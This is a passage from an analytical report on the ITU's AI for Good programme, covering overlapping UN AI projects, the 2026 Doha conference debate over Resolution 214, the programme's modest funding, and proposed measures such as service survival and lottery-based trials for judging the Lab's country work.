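Overlap between UN bodies is easier to document. The UN's yearly catalogue of its AI projects grew from 406 entries in 2024 to 729 in 2025. At the May 2025 workshop, Bhutan presented its score on UNDP's readiness test (2.6 out of 5), and an ITU consultant presented the ITU's study of AI capacity in 21 Asia-Pacific countries. Besides applying the UN blueprint, Lesotho has a farming advice project with the ITU and the UN's food agency and takes part in an ITU challenge on generative AI. With overlapping projects like these, a small ministry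 could spend much of its time in meetings with UN staff.

The ITU points to a working group of more than 60 UN bodies, which it runs with UNESCO, and to a public website for searching over 800 UN projects. The website helps people find duplicate projects, but someone still has to close them. In 2025 the ITU also reviewed more than 100 of its own AI activities to decide which to expand, keep or end. The review was sensible, but the ITU does not tell its Council which activities it ended, if any.

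The most serious criticism seems to be that the ITU counts events instead of outcomes. Its announcement at the end of the 2026 summit week, in eTrade for all's *Geneva Digital Week unites the world to harness AI for humanity* (2026), opens with the number of participants and their countries. The report to the Council similarly gives the numbers of members, hubs, courses and projects.

The ITU can fairly reply that bringing people together is part of its job, and that some of its work goes further. It has used AI to map where people in 33 countries live beyond the reach of mobile disaster warnings, and it is training regulators in Somalia and Madagascar to use the map. A regulator can use such a map to ask an operator for a new mast. The measure of success would then be how many more people receive a warning before a flood.

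### What governments decided in Doha

The ITU's member states set its priorities at a Plenipotentiary Conference every four years. In 2022 they adopted *Resolution 214*, instructing the agency to focus its AI work on telecoms and to continue AI for Good with other UN bodies. The Lab's work on health and farming depends mostly on the second instruction.

Several governments wanted to change the resolution at the 2026 conference, which met in Doha in November. The United States proposed to ban ITU work that supports AI governance, regulation and ethics, according to CircleID's *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution*, an opinion piece that opposes the change. Such a ban could have affected the Lab's policy pillar, because advising a government on its AI strategy is hard to separate from governance. India made a joint proposal with China and Viet Nam, which the piece calls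 modest. The ITU's role was already in dispute in January, when a group drafting the ITU's strategy for 2028–2031 failed to agree on a text, partly because some members wanted to confine it to technical matters, according to the RCC, a regional telecoms body of mainly post-Soviet states.

*Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the conference ended on 27 November with agreement on AI standards, on the secure use of AI and on helping developing countries "build the skills and capacity to benefit from AI". The last of these describes the Lab's purpose well, which suggests that the programme is safe, although Gibson's list of priorities does not mention the Lab or any sum for AI. The outcome of the American proposal is not public because, according to CircleID, only authorised users can open the conference's provisional Final Acts.

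The known funding is modest. The ITU's staff had asked the Council for more AI funding, and in spring 2026 the Council set aside CHF 1.0 million to pay 18 consultants and short-term staff at AI for Good in 2026 and 2027, according to the ITU. If the money pays for no one else, that is about CHF 56,000 each over two years. The money came from savings in the 2025 budget, so AI for Good itself relies partly on temporary funding, a weakness that ends many pilots.

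### How to judge the Lab in a country

The concept note defines success mostly by activities, such as training sessions held and datasets released. Better measures would track what happens to a service after the Lab's support ends.

| What to measure | Good evidence | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | A ministry still pays for the service a year after the Lab's credits run out | Prototypes at the final showcase |
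| Use | People who use it every month | Downloads or registrations |
| Effect | Better results than in similar places without it | Satisfied users |
| Errors | Rates of wrong answers for each language and group | One average accuracy figure |
| Skills | Officials who now test AI systems before buying them | Certificates |
| Transfer | A foreign team runs an adapted dataset or model in a live service | Datasets available online |

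Whether a project survives is the easiest measure to check and probably the most revealing, since a ministry seldom keeps paying for something it finds useless. Survival alone doesn't prove that a project works, because governments also keep bad systems out of habit or pride.

Effects are harder to measure because the country has to record conditions before the service starts, and some places have to go without it for a while. A ministry that cannot reach every district at once could choose the first ones by lottery, which costs little and gives a fair comparison. To detect an effect as small as the one in the East African text-message experiments, an increase from 20 to about 23 per cent of farmers, an evaluator would need roughly 2,300 farmers in each group, and more if the lottery were between districts instead of individual farmers. India could find that many in a single district, and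 so could Zambia if the service works by phone, but a prototype with 50 users would have too few to detect an effect of this size in any country.
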